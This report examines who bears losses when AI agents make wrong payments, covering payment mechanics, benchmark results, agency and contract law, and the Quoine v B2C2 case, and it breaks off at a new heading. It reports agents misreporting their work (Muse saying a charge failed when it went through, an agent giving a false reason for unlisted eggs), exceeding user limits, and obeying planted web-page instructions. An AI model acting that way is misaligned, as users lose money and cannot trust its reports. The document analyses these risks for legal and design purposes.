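# Who bears the loss when an AI agent spends money wrongly

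## Agent payments, the parties to them and the ways they go wrong

An agent payment is a payment that an AI system chooses and carries out for someone who did not approve every detail of it. The AI system is the agent, the person or firm whose money it spends is the user (the "principal" in agency law), and the company that builds or runs the agent is the provider. With an ordinary automatic payment, such as a monthly electricity bill, the customer fixes the payee and the date beforehand. With an agent payment, the user sets only a goal. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade body of American retail banks, gives the example of an instruction to find and buy the best laptop under $500 for a 13-year-old. The agent then chooses the laptop, the shop and when to buy.

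An AI agent sometimes chooses badly, and someone loses money. Who bears the loss depends on contract law, payment law, card network rules and the provider's terms. Lawmakers and card companies wrote most of the older rules for a human buyer who either made a particular payment or did not.

Participants at the Association's symposium on the subject in autumn 2025 largely agreed that few such tools were in use. That changed within a year. Meta launched its agent, Muse, in September 2026. By early November it had passed 11 million users in the United States and Canada (Ingham, 2026, *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*), and it reached Britain later that month. OpenAI also launched its own agents, called Dots, in September, for subscribers paying $100 a month. On 2 December it opened them to the $20 tier and to Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (Forlini, 2026,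 *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Between those dates, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, a means of payment for its agents, which so far serves only American subscribers to the $100 tier.

None of these figures counts purchases, and people who use an agent may not let it pay. Most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money, according to *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026). Amazon stops agents from buying on its platform, and United Airlines has said that it will block them from booking tickets. Still, 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), so agents would make many purchases even if only a small share of those people let them pay.

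### From instruction to settlement

In a purchase that goes right, a user asks an agent for a hotel room, and the provider's software turns the request into searches, compares rooms and fills in the hotel's booking form. If the agent pays through ChatGPT Wallet, it then has to stop for the user's approval. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face or fingerprint check, which leaves a record of what the user allowed.

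The card network, such as Visa, now creates a token, a stand-in for the real card number that has a separate expiry date and security code. The real card is charged, but neither the agent nor the hotel sees its number (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*). The purchase then runs much like any other online card payment. The hotel sends the token and the amount to its acquirer, the bank or processor that collects card payments for it. The acquirer sends a request to the network, which matches the token to the real card and forwards the request to the issuer, the bank that gave the user the card. The issuer checks that the card is active, that it has money or credit available and that nothing looks like fraud, and answers within seconds.

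The issuer's approval only reserves the money. The hotel must then submit the charge, usually at booking for a prepaid rate and often at the stay for a flexible one. Settlement typically takes a few days, during which the issuer pays through the network, the acquirer deducts its fees and credits the hotel, and the charge appears on the user's statement.

| Party | What it sees | What it controls |
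|---|---|---|
| User | The instruction, any approval screen, the statement | The wording of the instruction, the limits, the card |
| Provider | The instruction, the settings, the agent's steps | How the agent interprets an instruction and when it must stop and ask |
| Merchant | The order, the token, perhaps a sign that the buyer is an agent | Price, cancellation terms, delivery, returns, whether to admit agents |
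| Acquirer | The merchant, the amount, the token | Which merchants it serves and on what terms |
| Card network | The token, the card behind it, the amount | The tokens and the rules for disputes |
| Issuer | The cardholder, the merchant's name, the amount | Whether to approve the charge, and the first response to a complaint |

Only the top two rows contain the instruction. Neither the hotel nor the bank knows that there was a price cap. The law firm FBT Gibbons, in an article on disputed agent purchases, lists five things needed to reconstruct such a purchase: what the user asked for, what permissions were in force when the agent acted, why the agent chose as it did, what terms the merchant showed, and on what basis the payment went through. The provider probably holds the first three, the merchant the fourth and the payment companies the fifth.

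### Approving each purchase, or setting limits in advance

Meta's Muse also stops at the checkout to get the user's approval for each purchase, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). On one of its payment routes, the agent gets a virtual card that works only for the approved purchase.

In the other arrangement, the user sets limits beforehand (up to $600, hotels only, this week) and the agent spends within them. OpenAI expects its users to do this eventually, with limits on spending, categories or periods. Under the Consumer Bankers Association's strict definition, only this second arrangement is an agentic payment, because the consumer consents in advance, with conditions, and takes no part at the moment of payment. A Wallet purchase does not meet that definition because it includes a fingerprint check.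 Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, argues that approval of each purchase will not and should not last, because an agent that needs it is merely "a faster checkout button".

An approval screen gives the user a chance to catch a mistake, but it also weakens any later complaint, because a user who tapped "approve" beneath a total of $1,900 will find it hard to deny having agreed to it. The screen also helps only with what it displays. GeekRadar points out that the total can look plausible even when the shoe size is wrong. A hotel's cancellation terms are just as easy to miss.

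When the user sets limits in advance, nobody reviews each purchase before the agent pays. The limits instruct the agent and later become the standard for judging whether it made a mistake. Anything the user forgot to include can't guide the agent or help show that it went wrong. FBT Gibbons adds that companies are already allocating risk through such design choices, whether or not they think of it that way. A provider that lets its agent buy without asking the user below some threshold has partly decided who will bear the loss from a bad purchase below it.

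### The $1,900 hotel room

Suppose a user has given an agent standing permission to pay for travel, and tells it to book a refundable room for at most $600. The agent books a non-refundable one for $1,900. The token is valid, the issuer approves the charge, the hotel confirms the room, and the user learns of the booking from the confirmation e-mail.

The agent went over the price cap by $1,300. It also ignored the word "refundable", so under the hotel's terms the user cannot simply cancel to undo the overspending. Nobody has stolen anything, and the hotel has charged its advertised price for a room it is ready to provide.

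The Information's *Meta's Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414* (September 2026) describes a real case of this kind. The details here come from Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), a machine-written French summary, so they call for some caution. According to the summary, a journalist asked Muse to book two nights at a Marriott in Santa Monica. Muse reported that the payment had failed and the card had not been charged, but the charge had gone through. Muse had also made two separate bookings for the same stay. Hotel staff cancelled one, which saved the journalist from paying a further $408 before taxes and fees.

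### Five kinds of wrong payment

The most familiar kind of wrong payment involves stolen credentials. For example, a thief gets the password to someone's agent account and has the agent buy gift cards. FBT Gibbons does not regard this as a genuine delegated transaction, and intuitions about card fraud apply to it fairly well. The law generally treats it as an unauthorised payment, meaning one made without the account holder's authority, and the holder usually gets a refund.

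The $1,900 room is an out-of-scope purchase because it breaks a limit the user set. So is the second Marriott room, assuming the journalist wanted only one room. Detecting such a purchase requires having the user's instruction and comparing it with the order.

Suppose the user in the hotel example had not asked for a refundable room, and the agent booked a non-refundable one at $590 when the same hotel offered a refundable one at $595. This would be a poor in-scope purchase. The agent would have kept to every stated limit, but the user would still have good reason to be annoyed. Wagman gives the example of a family holiday on a $5,000 budget with a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. FBT Gibbons describes a household agent that reorders groceries from the wrong shop at a much higher price.

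The user's own instruction can also be wrong. If someone types $6,000 instead of $600, or March instead of May, the agent does as it was told, whereas a human travel agent might have called to check. Fault is harder to assign when the instruction is vague. If the user wrote "somewhere near the conference" and the agent chose a room five miles away, the fault could lie with the instruction or with the agent's interpretation of it, and the user and the provider will no doubt disagree about which.

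Finally, a seller or a web page can deceive the agent. A booking page might display "free cancellation" where an agent will read it and bury the true terms elsewhere, or hide text that instructs any visiting agent to book the most expensive rate. Wagman's holiday example includes a milder case, in which the airline's agent makes a counteroffer that quietly drops the checked bags and the family's agent accepts it. That may be hard bargaining rather than deceit, and a buyer has a much better claim against a seller who misled the agent than against one who out-negotiated it. A deceived agent will often make an out-of-scope purchase as well, but in this case there is a wrongdoer to pursue.

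### "Misauthorized" purchases

FBT Gibbons sorts disputes more coarsely, into transactions that are plainly unauthorised, plainly authorised, or somewhere in between, which the firm calls "misauthorized". In a misauthorized transaction, the user delegated something to a genuine agent and the merchant may have had good reason to trust the order, but the result still seems unauthorised once someone challenges it. This category includes out-of-scope purchases, poor in-scope purchases and some purchases made on vague instructions.

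Each party could defend its part in the booking of the $1,900 room. The user never agreed to that price. The hotel received a valid order with no warning attached and held the room. The issuer saw a valid token and an ordinary charge. The provider can point to the standing permission to pay for travel. All of these claims can be true, but the payment system must still classify the complaint under an existing heading, such as fraud, defective goods or user error, and none of them fits well.

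The category describes these disputes accurately, but it combines two different problems. An out-of-scope purchase raises a problem of proof. Anyone who has the instruction can see that $1,900 is more than $600, but the provider holds the best copy and may have to pay. For a poor in-scope purchase, even a perfect record would not settle the dispute, because someone must still decide what a reasonable user would have wanted and whether this user has simply had second thoughts. The firm's own scheme is unclear on this point. It counts a purchase as plainly authorised when the agent stayed within bounds and the user merely regrets the result, and as misauthorised when the agent kept to the configured rules but missed the user's real expectations. The non-refundable room at $590 could fit either description.

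An early incident with Muse raised the same uncertainty, although it concerned a sale. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes a man who had Muse handle a Facebook Marketplace listing. The agent agreed a price with a buyer, gave out the man's address and arranged a pickup, and he didn't realise anyone was coming. He posted screenshots and Meta began an investigation, but at the time of the report it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or acted on authority it already had.

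### Moving the loss and undoing the booking

There are two quite different ways to help the user with the $1,900 room.

One remedy is to let the booking stand and have someone compensate the user. The hotel keeps its money and the user keeps the room. The provider might, for example, pay the user $1,300 if the room is of some use, or the full $1,900 if it is of no use. This is a matter of loss allocation, the rule that decides who ultimately bears the loss.

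The other is reversal, in which the hotel cancels the booking and takes back the room, and the user gets the $1,900 back. If the stay is two months off, the hotel will probably sell the room again and lose little. If it is seven in the evening on the day of arrival, the hotel has an empty room, and the reversal has shifted the loss onto a business that did nothing wrong. Somebody could then compensate the hotel, so a reversal can still leave open the question of who should bear the loss.

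Card disputes tend to blur the two. A chargeback takes a card payment back from the merchant through the card network after the cardholder disputes it, but it moves only money. A hotel can put a room back on sale, but a restaurant cannot recover a dinner that the customer has eaten. Some payment systems also have finality, which means they will not undo a payment after a certain point. Compensation may then be the only remedy left.

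Wagman lists the parties who might bear the loss from an agent's misjudgment, including the user who gave an ambiguous instruction, the provider whose model misread it and the merchant whose agent extracted worse terms. Wagman writes that no rule now decides among them, but that is too strong as a description of what happens to the money, because a loss stays where it first fell unless a rule moves it. In the case of the $1,900 room, the user bears the loss.

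## How often AI agents misspend, and what causes it

Most of the evidence on how often agents misspend comes from staged tests. Researchers give a model a budget and access to a shop, usually a simulated one, and compare what it buys with what they told it to buy. Models improve quickly, so results from 2025 are already out of date, but they help show which mistakes newer models have mostly stopped making.

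### Breaking a stated limit

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, an early test of agents' bargaining, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) paired nine language models as buyers and sellers of 50 real products (cars, electronics and property). They told each buyer to refuse any price above its budget, and ran the negotiations at five budgets, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's cost. GPT-4o-mini broke the budget least often, in 0.36% of cases, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, did so most often, in 11.76%. Buyers broke the budget only when it was below the retail price, where they should often have walked away.

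When given a generous budget, some buyers told the seller what it was, the seller raised its price towards it, and the buyers agreed to pay more than the retail price. The stronger models of the time, such as o3 and GPT-4.1, didn't do this.

When they didn't have to haggle, agents already kept to budgets well in 2025. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models in a mock online shop where only one of the eight products on a page fitted the stated budget. Six models always chose that product, and the seventh, Claude Sonnet 3.5, missed it in 4% of trials. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) reported a similar result for sixteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When an otherwise suitable item cost 20% more than the user's limit, the agents went ahead with the purchase in 0.4% of cases.

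The $1,900 hotel room may be a more likely accident than that result suggests, because Shimizu and colleagues gave each model the price and the limit side by side, whereas an agent in a real shop has to work out the total itself. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) tested 22 agent configurations on 291 tasks that involved buying baskets of goods with coupons. The agents kept within a price cap in only 85% of their answers, probably because the sums are harder. When the user asked to spend "around" some amount, they landed in the intended range 49% of the time. They often missed it by treating the figure as a ceiling and spending too little. Sometimes a website doesn't give the total at all. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a test of merchants' websites, describes an agent that has read everything a page shows for the chosen dates and still can't tell whether the stay fits the budget.

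### Poor purchases within the limit

Agents do much worse when the user hasn't forbidden the purchase but probably wouldn't want it. Shimizu and colleagues changed one feature of a clothing or hotel offer at a time to see what would make an agent hold back. A warning that the item was a poor match for the user's taste had little effect, and the models still went ahead in 89% of cases. With non-refundable hotel rooms, the outcome depended mostly on the user's wording. Agents held back from booking such a room in 81% of cases under a cautious standing instruction, but in only 10% under a permissive one, close to "just buy the best match". A user who forgets to ask for a refundable room therefore can't rely on the agent to avoid a non-refundable one.

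It is less clear whether all of these purchases count as errors. The researchers asked fifteen people to play the user and say how much the agent could do on its own. When the offer was a poor match, 29% of answers let the agent buy without checking, 47% wanted it to ask first and 24% ruled out the purchase. Even when nothing was wrong with the offer, 37 of 63 answers did not let the agent buy without checking. Any published rate of poor purchases therefore depends heavily on whose standard the researchers used.

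Some poor purchases come from the way a shop presents its goods. Allouah and colleagues shuffled the products on their page and labelled some at random. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product about five times as often when the product was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner. An "Overall Pick" label raised the chance that a model chose a product from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. When one of eight otherwise identical items cost 1% less, GPT-4o failed to choose it in 26% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in 0.5%.

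Response speed also distorted agents' choices. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated markets of up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, with agents acting for both. Depending on the model, buyers' agents accepted the first offer to arrive 60% to 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. A business gained 10 to 30 times more from answering quickly than from improving its offer.

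The user may never notice such a loss. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which Anthropic let agents running its Claude models trade the belongings of 69 employees. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without going back to their users for approval. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. In parallel runs, the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, paid $2.45 less for the same item than the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and the median price was $12. The employees still rated the two models' deals as equally fair.

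### Paying twice and paying dishonest sellers

Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, tested twelve current models with tiny amounts of real money. The agents bought financial data from simulated sellers and paid in USDC, a digital token worth a dollar, often a tenth of a cent at a time. Each model attempted 80 tasks, 26 of which centred on sellers trying to cheat. Of the 960 runs, 175 failed. Of those failed runs, 119 contained a payment or budget error, which is about one in eight of all runs.

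Models varied widely around the average. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each completed 79 of the 80 tasks and made no payment or budget errors, while GPT-6 Luna passed only two of the 26 tasks with a cheating seller. Agents accepted 60 of 343 quotes that were above the seller's own list price. When a seller demanded a second payment for data the agent had already bought, the agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine of the demands it met, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same company, paid all nine. Much of the risk therefore depends on the provider's choice of model, which the user may not know.

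AI agents also varied in how well they resisted deception in 2025. Bansal and colleagues let businesses invent credentials and reviews, or plant text disguised as instructions to the buyer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but GPT-4o and two small open models were more susceptible, and often sent all their payments to the dishonest business when it planted instructions.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) was a less controlled test, in which an AI agent ran a real office shop. In the first phase, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, staff talked the agent into selling metal cubes well below cost. Newer models, better tools and compulsory checks on prices and delivery times largely ended the loss-making weeks, but determined customers could still fool the agent. A machine-written entry in an incident database, OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation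 in Real-World Trials* (2025), puts the losses in offices and newsrooms at over $1,000. The agent lost money mostly as a seller, because a human still approved its purchases, so the project is weaker evidence about how agents buy than about how easily they can be persuaded.

### Losses in real use

A much larger error occurred in February 2026, when a stranger on social media asked Lobstar Wilde, a cryptocurrency trading agent built by the developer Nik Pash, for 4 SOL, a modest amount of one currency. The agent instead sent about 52.4 million tokens of another, LOBSTAR. The transfer was made on a blockchain, so no bank could reverse it. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) values the tokens at about $442,000. Sikder's *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin* (2026) gives roughly $250,000 and says that the agent sent 1,000 times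 the amount it intended. The recipient sold part of the tokens for about $40,000, which suggests that both valuations are unreliable.

Many reports blamed a misplaced decimal point. *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (BlockEden.xyz, 2026) relays Pash's own explanation that the agent crashed and lost its record of the conversation, then misjudged its balance because it left out tokens it already held.

Losses from ordinary shopping are smaller. The double Marriott booking by Meta's Muse nearly cost a journalist another $408. *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes how, in November 2026, an investor named Matt Smith received 72 eggs that weren't on his shopping list. The agent first suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of the list, but the list had no such line. Smith had also missed the eggs when he checked out the basket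 himself.

### Why a failure rate is not a loss rate

These results don't show how likely a user's next purchase is to go wrong. *Agent Money Benchmark* includes a cheating seller in a third of its tasks by design, and nobody knows how often agents meet such sellers in ordinary use. Each model attempted each task only once, and even a score of 79 out of 80 is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of about 7% on tasks of that kind. The benchmark's makers also operate the gateway they used to run the models, so they may have a commercial interest in the subject.

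An agent can fail a test and still spend less than one that passes. In one published example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed because it paid a seller another $0.001 for a document it had already bought, but it spent only $0.013 in all. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly refused the repeat charge, bought the document from another seller for $0.010 and passed, having spent $0.022. The benchmark's headline figure for Claude Fable 5.2, $21 wasted per $100, is mostly the cost of running the model on research questions that it answered imperfectly, and hardly any of it went to sellers.

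Complaints would be a better measure, but banks would have trouble counting them. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that banks may not see the user's instruction. Without it, they can't tell an agent's error from a user's change of mind. A count of complaints would also miss people like the employees in Project Deal, who paid more and were content.

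### Who could have prevented each error

The causes matter as much as the rates, because one economic argument would charge each loss to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply.

If an agent misreads a clear instruction, the provider is usually best placed to catch the error, because it holds both the instruction and the order before any money moves. Comparing two amounts, such as $1,900 and $600, takes a line of ordinary code, and checking the word "refundable" against a hotel's terms might take one more call to a model. Shimizu and colleagues tried using a second, cheaper model to check whether the product information settled the user's stated concern. This stopped every purchase made on weak evidence and interrupted the user 181 times, compared with 657 if the agent had always asked. But they had planted the weaknesses themselves, and catching them in a real shop would be harder.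 The second model also has to judge differently from the first. In Project Vend, Anthropic added a supervising agent built on the same model as the shopkeeper agent, and the supervisor approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

When a limit is missing, it is harder to say who is at fault. Only the user knows that a non-refundable room would be a problem, but a user who has to foresee every such problem saves little work by using an agent. The provider can ask, but answering takes the user's attention. Shimizu and colleagues found that 30 to 40 answers from one person could predict about 79% of that person's other decisions about what an agent could buy on its own. For the one person they tested on both clothes and hotels, answers about clothes did little to predict decisions about hotels.

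Asking users for approval also prevents less overreach than one might expect. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Some people reviewed each action individually, while others set standing rules in advance. The share of the seven excessive actions that was blocked was 20 percentage points lower under standing rules. Most of these rules told the agent to ask the user, and users tended to agree when it did. Users had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through under the rules.

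Sometimes there is a spending limit, but it is wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical company that authorises $20,000 when it meant $10,000 and corrects the figure during a negotiation. The agent read the limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the corrected limit. The company made the typing error, but whoever built the agent could have made it reread the limit just before paying, with almost no extra work. Merchants can easily help too. For example, a hotel that shows the full price of a stay lets the agent apply the limit correctly.

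The provider can also catch most invented facts. Before checkout, its software could compare the basket with the user's list and ask about any eggs that weren't on it. Smith could have caught them by reading the basket, but that was part of the work he had handed over. The Lobstar case had no separate provider to blame. Pash could have made the agent look up its balance on the blockchain instead of relying on memory, or capped the size of any single transfer. Either precaution would have been trivial compared with the sum involved.

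Repeated execution is probably the easiest error to prevent, but it can be ruinous if nobody prevents it, as it was for the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. The agent's software only needs to record each payment and check that record before paying again. Merchants can help by asking customers to confirm a second identical order, though this may annoy the occasional customer who does want two, such as a guest booking two hotel rooms.

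A deceptive seller could avoid the loss at no expense by being honest, but buyers can't rely on that as a safeguard. Identity checks don't always help either. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) describes a genuine seller that passes every identity check and delivers a real service, but charges 30% more than its own list price. The provider can catch this by comparing the two prices. Acquirers and marketplaces can investigate sellers and expel the bad ones, but this costs more and will sometimes shut out honest businesses. Much of the harm happens after all of these checks. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models ran simulated online businesses, and every model gave some of its purchasing budget to fraudulent suppliers. Most of that money was lost after the deal was signed, over half of it on defective goods. A buyer who has already paid for defective goods needs a way to get the money back.

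## When an agent's purchase binds its user

Whether the user in the hotel example can get the $1,900 back from the hotel depends first on whether they have a contract with it. If they do, the hotel may keep the money, and the user must seek compensation from someone else. Without a contract, the hotel has no right to the money. Payment statutes use their own tests of authority, so the user may still owe the hotel even after the bank refunds the charge.

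### Actual, implied and apparent authority

When American judges decide whether someone must honour a deal that another person made for them, they often start from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of past court decisions. The Institute is a private body of lawyers and judges, so its text isn't law in itself, but courts give it a lot of weight. Under the Restatement, an agent's deal binds the principal (the person the agent acts for) if the agent had actual or apparent authority to make it.

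An agent has actual authority to take an action if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to take that action. An AI system probably does not have beliefs in this sense, so a court would likely ask how a reasonable person would have read the instruction. A reasonable person would not read "a refundable room for at most $600" as permission to book a non-refundable one for $1,900.

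Actual authority also covers some things the principal never mentioned. The rule, as quoted in Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching materials, covers acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. Someone whose job is to repair a car's brakes can probably order the parts, but can't open a laboratory to develop better brakes. In the hotel example, this implied authority would let the agent accept the hotel's ordinary house rules or pay a compulsory city tax within the $600. It wouldn't let the agent spend $1,900, because it applies only to what the instruction left open, and the user had set a price limit.

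A standing instruction leaves the agent more discretion over how to carry it out. *The Next AI Frontier*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives the example "Order my regular grocery order every Sunday". A user who never mentioned refunds also leaves the agent some discretion. If the agent books that user a non-refundable room at $590, it has probably stayed within its actual authority, and the user must pay.

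Apparent authority protects a third party who reasonably believes that the agent has authority and can trace that belief to something the principal said or did. Under *Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, an American federal appeals court, it can never arise solely from the agent's own acts. An AI agent therefore gains no authority by telling a hotel that it may spend up to $5,000. In the hotel example, however, the user gave the agent a working payment token and the use of the user's name, and a court could well treat that as a signal that the agent may buy. If it did, the $600 cap wouldn't help the user, because the hotel never saw it. If the cap had arrived with the order, the hotel could not reasonably have believed that the agent was free to spend $1,900.

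These rules fit less well when an agent fills in an ordinary web form, because the hotel thinks it is dealing with the user in person and has no belief about an agent. The Restatement has a fallback for similar cases, called estoppel. Someone who carelessly lets others believe that a transaction is on their account is liable to a third party who justifiably relied on that belief and suffered a loss as a result. A hotel that turned other guests away has relied on the booking in this sense, but one that can easily resell the room two months ahead may not have.

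A user can also make an unauthorised purchase binding by accepting it afterwards. In *Breach of Warranty of Authority*, a post on a legal blog, Ham explains that conduct can amount to acceptance, and that the purchase then counts as authorised from the start. A user who discovers the $1,900 booking, says nothing and sleeps in the room has probably accepted it.

### A claim with no defendant

If a human travel agent had booked the $1,900 room, the customer might still have had to pay the hotel, but could then have claimed the loss from the travel agent. Section 8.09 of the Restatement requires an agent to stay within its actual authority and follow the principal's lawful instructions. The customer could use the room to limit the loss and still bring the claim because, as Ham notes, an agent can't benefit when the principal accepts a purchase only to avoid a loss. If the travel agent had neither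 actual nor apparent authority, the customer would owe nothing, and the hotel could generally sue the travel agent for claiming authority it lacked.

An AI system can't be a defendant and has no money, so the user can't recover anything from it under section 8.09, although the user may still owe the hotel $1,900. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons who both agree to it, and Kleinberger (2011) writes in a textbook on agency law that a computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. The user could try to sue the provider instead, but unless a court treats the provider itself as the user's agent, the claim needs some other basis, such as the provider's contract with the user.

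It is also unclear whether the rules on authority apply to AI systems. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, courts had not applied them to autonomous systems as of October 2025. A court could apply the rules by analogy, or it could treat the AI system as a tool, like a telephone, so that every order it sends counts as the user's own. The second approach would be harsher on users, because they could not argue that the system exceeded its authority.

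### American rules on automated contracts

American legislation leans towards treating software as a tool. The main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two parties' software can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what it did. A person can also form a contract with a program. According to the official commentary, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. The user therefore can't escape the booking merely because nobody looked at it. But section 14 removes only that objection and leaves the effect of a mistake to ordinary contract law.

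Section 9 attributes an electronic order to a person if it was that person's act, which the commentary says includes the acts of the person's software. One of its examples is a computer programmed to reorder stock "within particular parameters". The $1,900 booking was outside the user's parameters, so the example doesn't quite cover it. A court would probably still attribute the booking to the user, because software that makes a mistake is still the user's tool.

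Section 10 covers errors, and one version in force is the Massachusetts Legislature's *Change or error during transmission of electronic record*. The drafters were mainly thinking of slips such as ordering 1,000 items from an automated website instead of 100. The buyer can cancel such an order only by meeting every condition in section 10(2), and the user in the hotel example would not meet them all.

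| Condition | The $1,900 room |
|---|---|
| The buyer is an individual | Met, though a company would fail |
| The individual made the error | Not met, because the instruction was correct and the agent broke it |
| The individual made it while dealing with another party's software | Doubtful, because the user dealt only with the agent, and the agent dealt with the hotel's website |
| That software gave no chance to prevent or correct the error | Not met if the website showed a confirmation page |
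| On learning of the error, the individual promptly reports it and disclaims the order | Possible as soon as the confirmation e-mail arrives |
| The individual takes reasonable steps to return whatever the seller provided | Easy before the stay |
| The individual has not used it or benefited from it | Met before the stay |

The commentary confirms that this rule covers only human errors. A user who typed $6,000 instead of $600 made a human error, but made it while instructing the agent. That user could argue that the agent is the provider's software and therefore counts as "another party's". The argument is weak, because section 10 concerns messages between the parties to a transaction, and the provider is not a party to the hotel booking.

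People can therefore have fewer rights when an agent buys for them. Someone who mistypes an order on a website with no confirmation page can cancel it, and the seller's terms can't remove that right. The right doesn't apply if the person's agent makes the same mistake on the same website.

Another part of section 10 might help users in future. If two parties agree on a security procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can cancel the effect of an error the procedure would have caught, including a machine's error. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as described by Davis Wright Tremaine, produces a signed record of what the user allowed, called a mandate. It can include a price limit and whether a booking must be refundable. If a hotel had agreed with the user to check orders against mandates but skipped the check, and the user's side had followed the procedure, the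 user would have a decent argument for cancelling.

The general law of mistake governs whatever section 10 does not cover. In the United States, a party can usually escape a contract because of its own mistake only if it did not bear the risk of that mistake and either the other side had reason to know of it or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. The hotel had no reason to know about the $600 cap. A court might also find that anyone who lets fallible software make purchases has accepted the risk of a mistake.

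### Quoine v B2C2

The Singapore Court of Appeal's judgment in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) covers a mistake of this kind in unusual detail. As far as the judges knew, nobody had previously tried to use the law of mistake to undo a contract made by trading algorithms.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the standing offers that kept its market going. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched outside prices and placed those offers. The warning that should have revealed the fault was switched off, and the offers on the exchange dwindled over the next six days.

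On the night of 19 April, the exchange's software calculated from the nearly empty market that two customers could no longer cover their loans of ether, a cryptocurrency. It automatically bought ether for them with bitcoin at the best price available. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software defaulted to 10 bitcoin per ether when it found too few offers to work from. The market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth some 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin.

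At 6.15 the next morning Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who had designed the software, e-mailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades without B2C2's agreement and took the bitcoin back, although under its terms a filled order was irreversible. B2C2 sued and won. Quoine relied on a risk notice on its website that allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that the notice was not part of the contract. Regulated stock exchanges, by contrast, write cancellation powers into their rules. On appeal, four of the five judges agreed that Quoine had broken its contract, though the court rejected a separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust.

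Quoine's main defence was that the two customers had bought by mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knows about the mistake. Under equity, a more flexible set of rules, a court can also set a contract aside if the other party ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

The majority held that there was no mistake about a term of the contract. Both sides' programs had worked as designed, and the price was the one at which they matched. The customers had wrongly assumed that the platform would not fail, which was a mistake about the circumstances of the deal. The judges compared the dispute to an English case, *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus*, in which a company settled a claim for the wrong amount because its employee had the wrong date for a ship's unloading. The other side noticed and kept quiet, and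 the settlement still stood.

The majority also said that the programmer's knowledge would have counted, from when he wrote the program until the contract was made, since nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened. The test was whether the programmer, Boonen, knew or should have known that only a mistaken buyer would accept his price, and whether he was trying to exploit such a mistake. The judges found that he was not trying to do so. He had included the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had lowered it twice and thought a trade at that price was unlikely. His e-mail didn't count against him, because he sent it after the trades.

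Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, agreed that there was no mistake about a term, but would have set the trades aside in equity. He asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what was happening. Any trader would have seen a fundamental error, as Boonen did the next morning, and Mance considered it unconscionable for B2C2 to keep the windfall. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". The majority answered that the parties had chosen to trade through algorithms, with no right to review the terms, and that a court should not give them that right afterwards.

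Mance's result seems fairer on these facts, but his approach works best when someone discovers the error quickly. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had already sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Nobody argued that those sales should prevent a reversal, but in another case the later buyers might have a strong claim to keep what they bought.

### Merchants that profit from an agent's mistake

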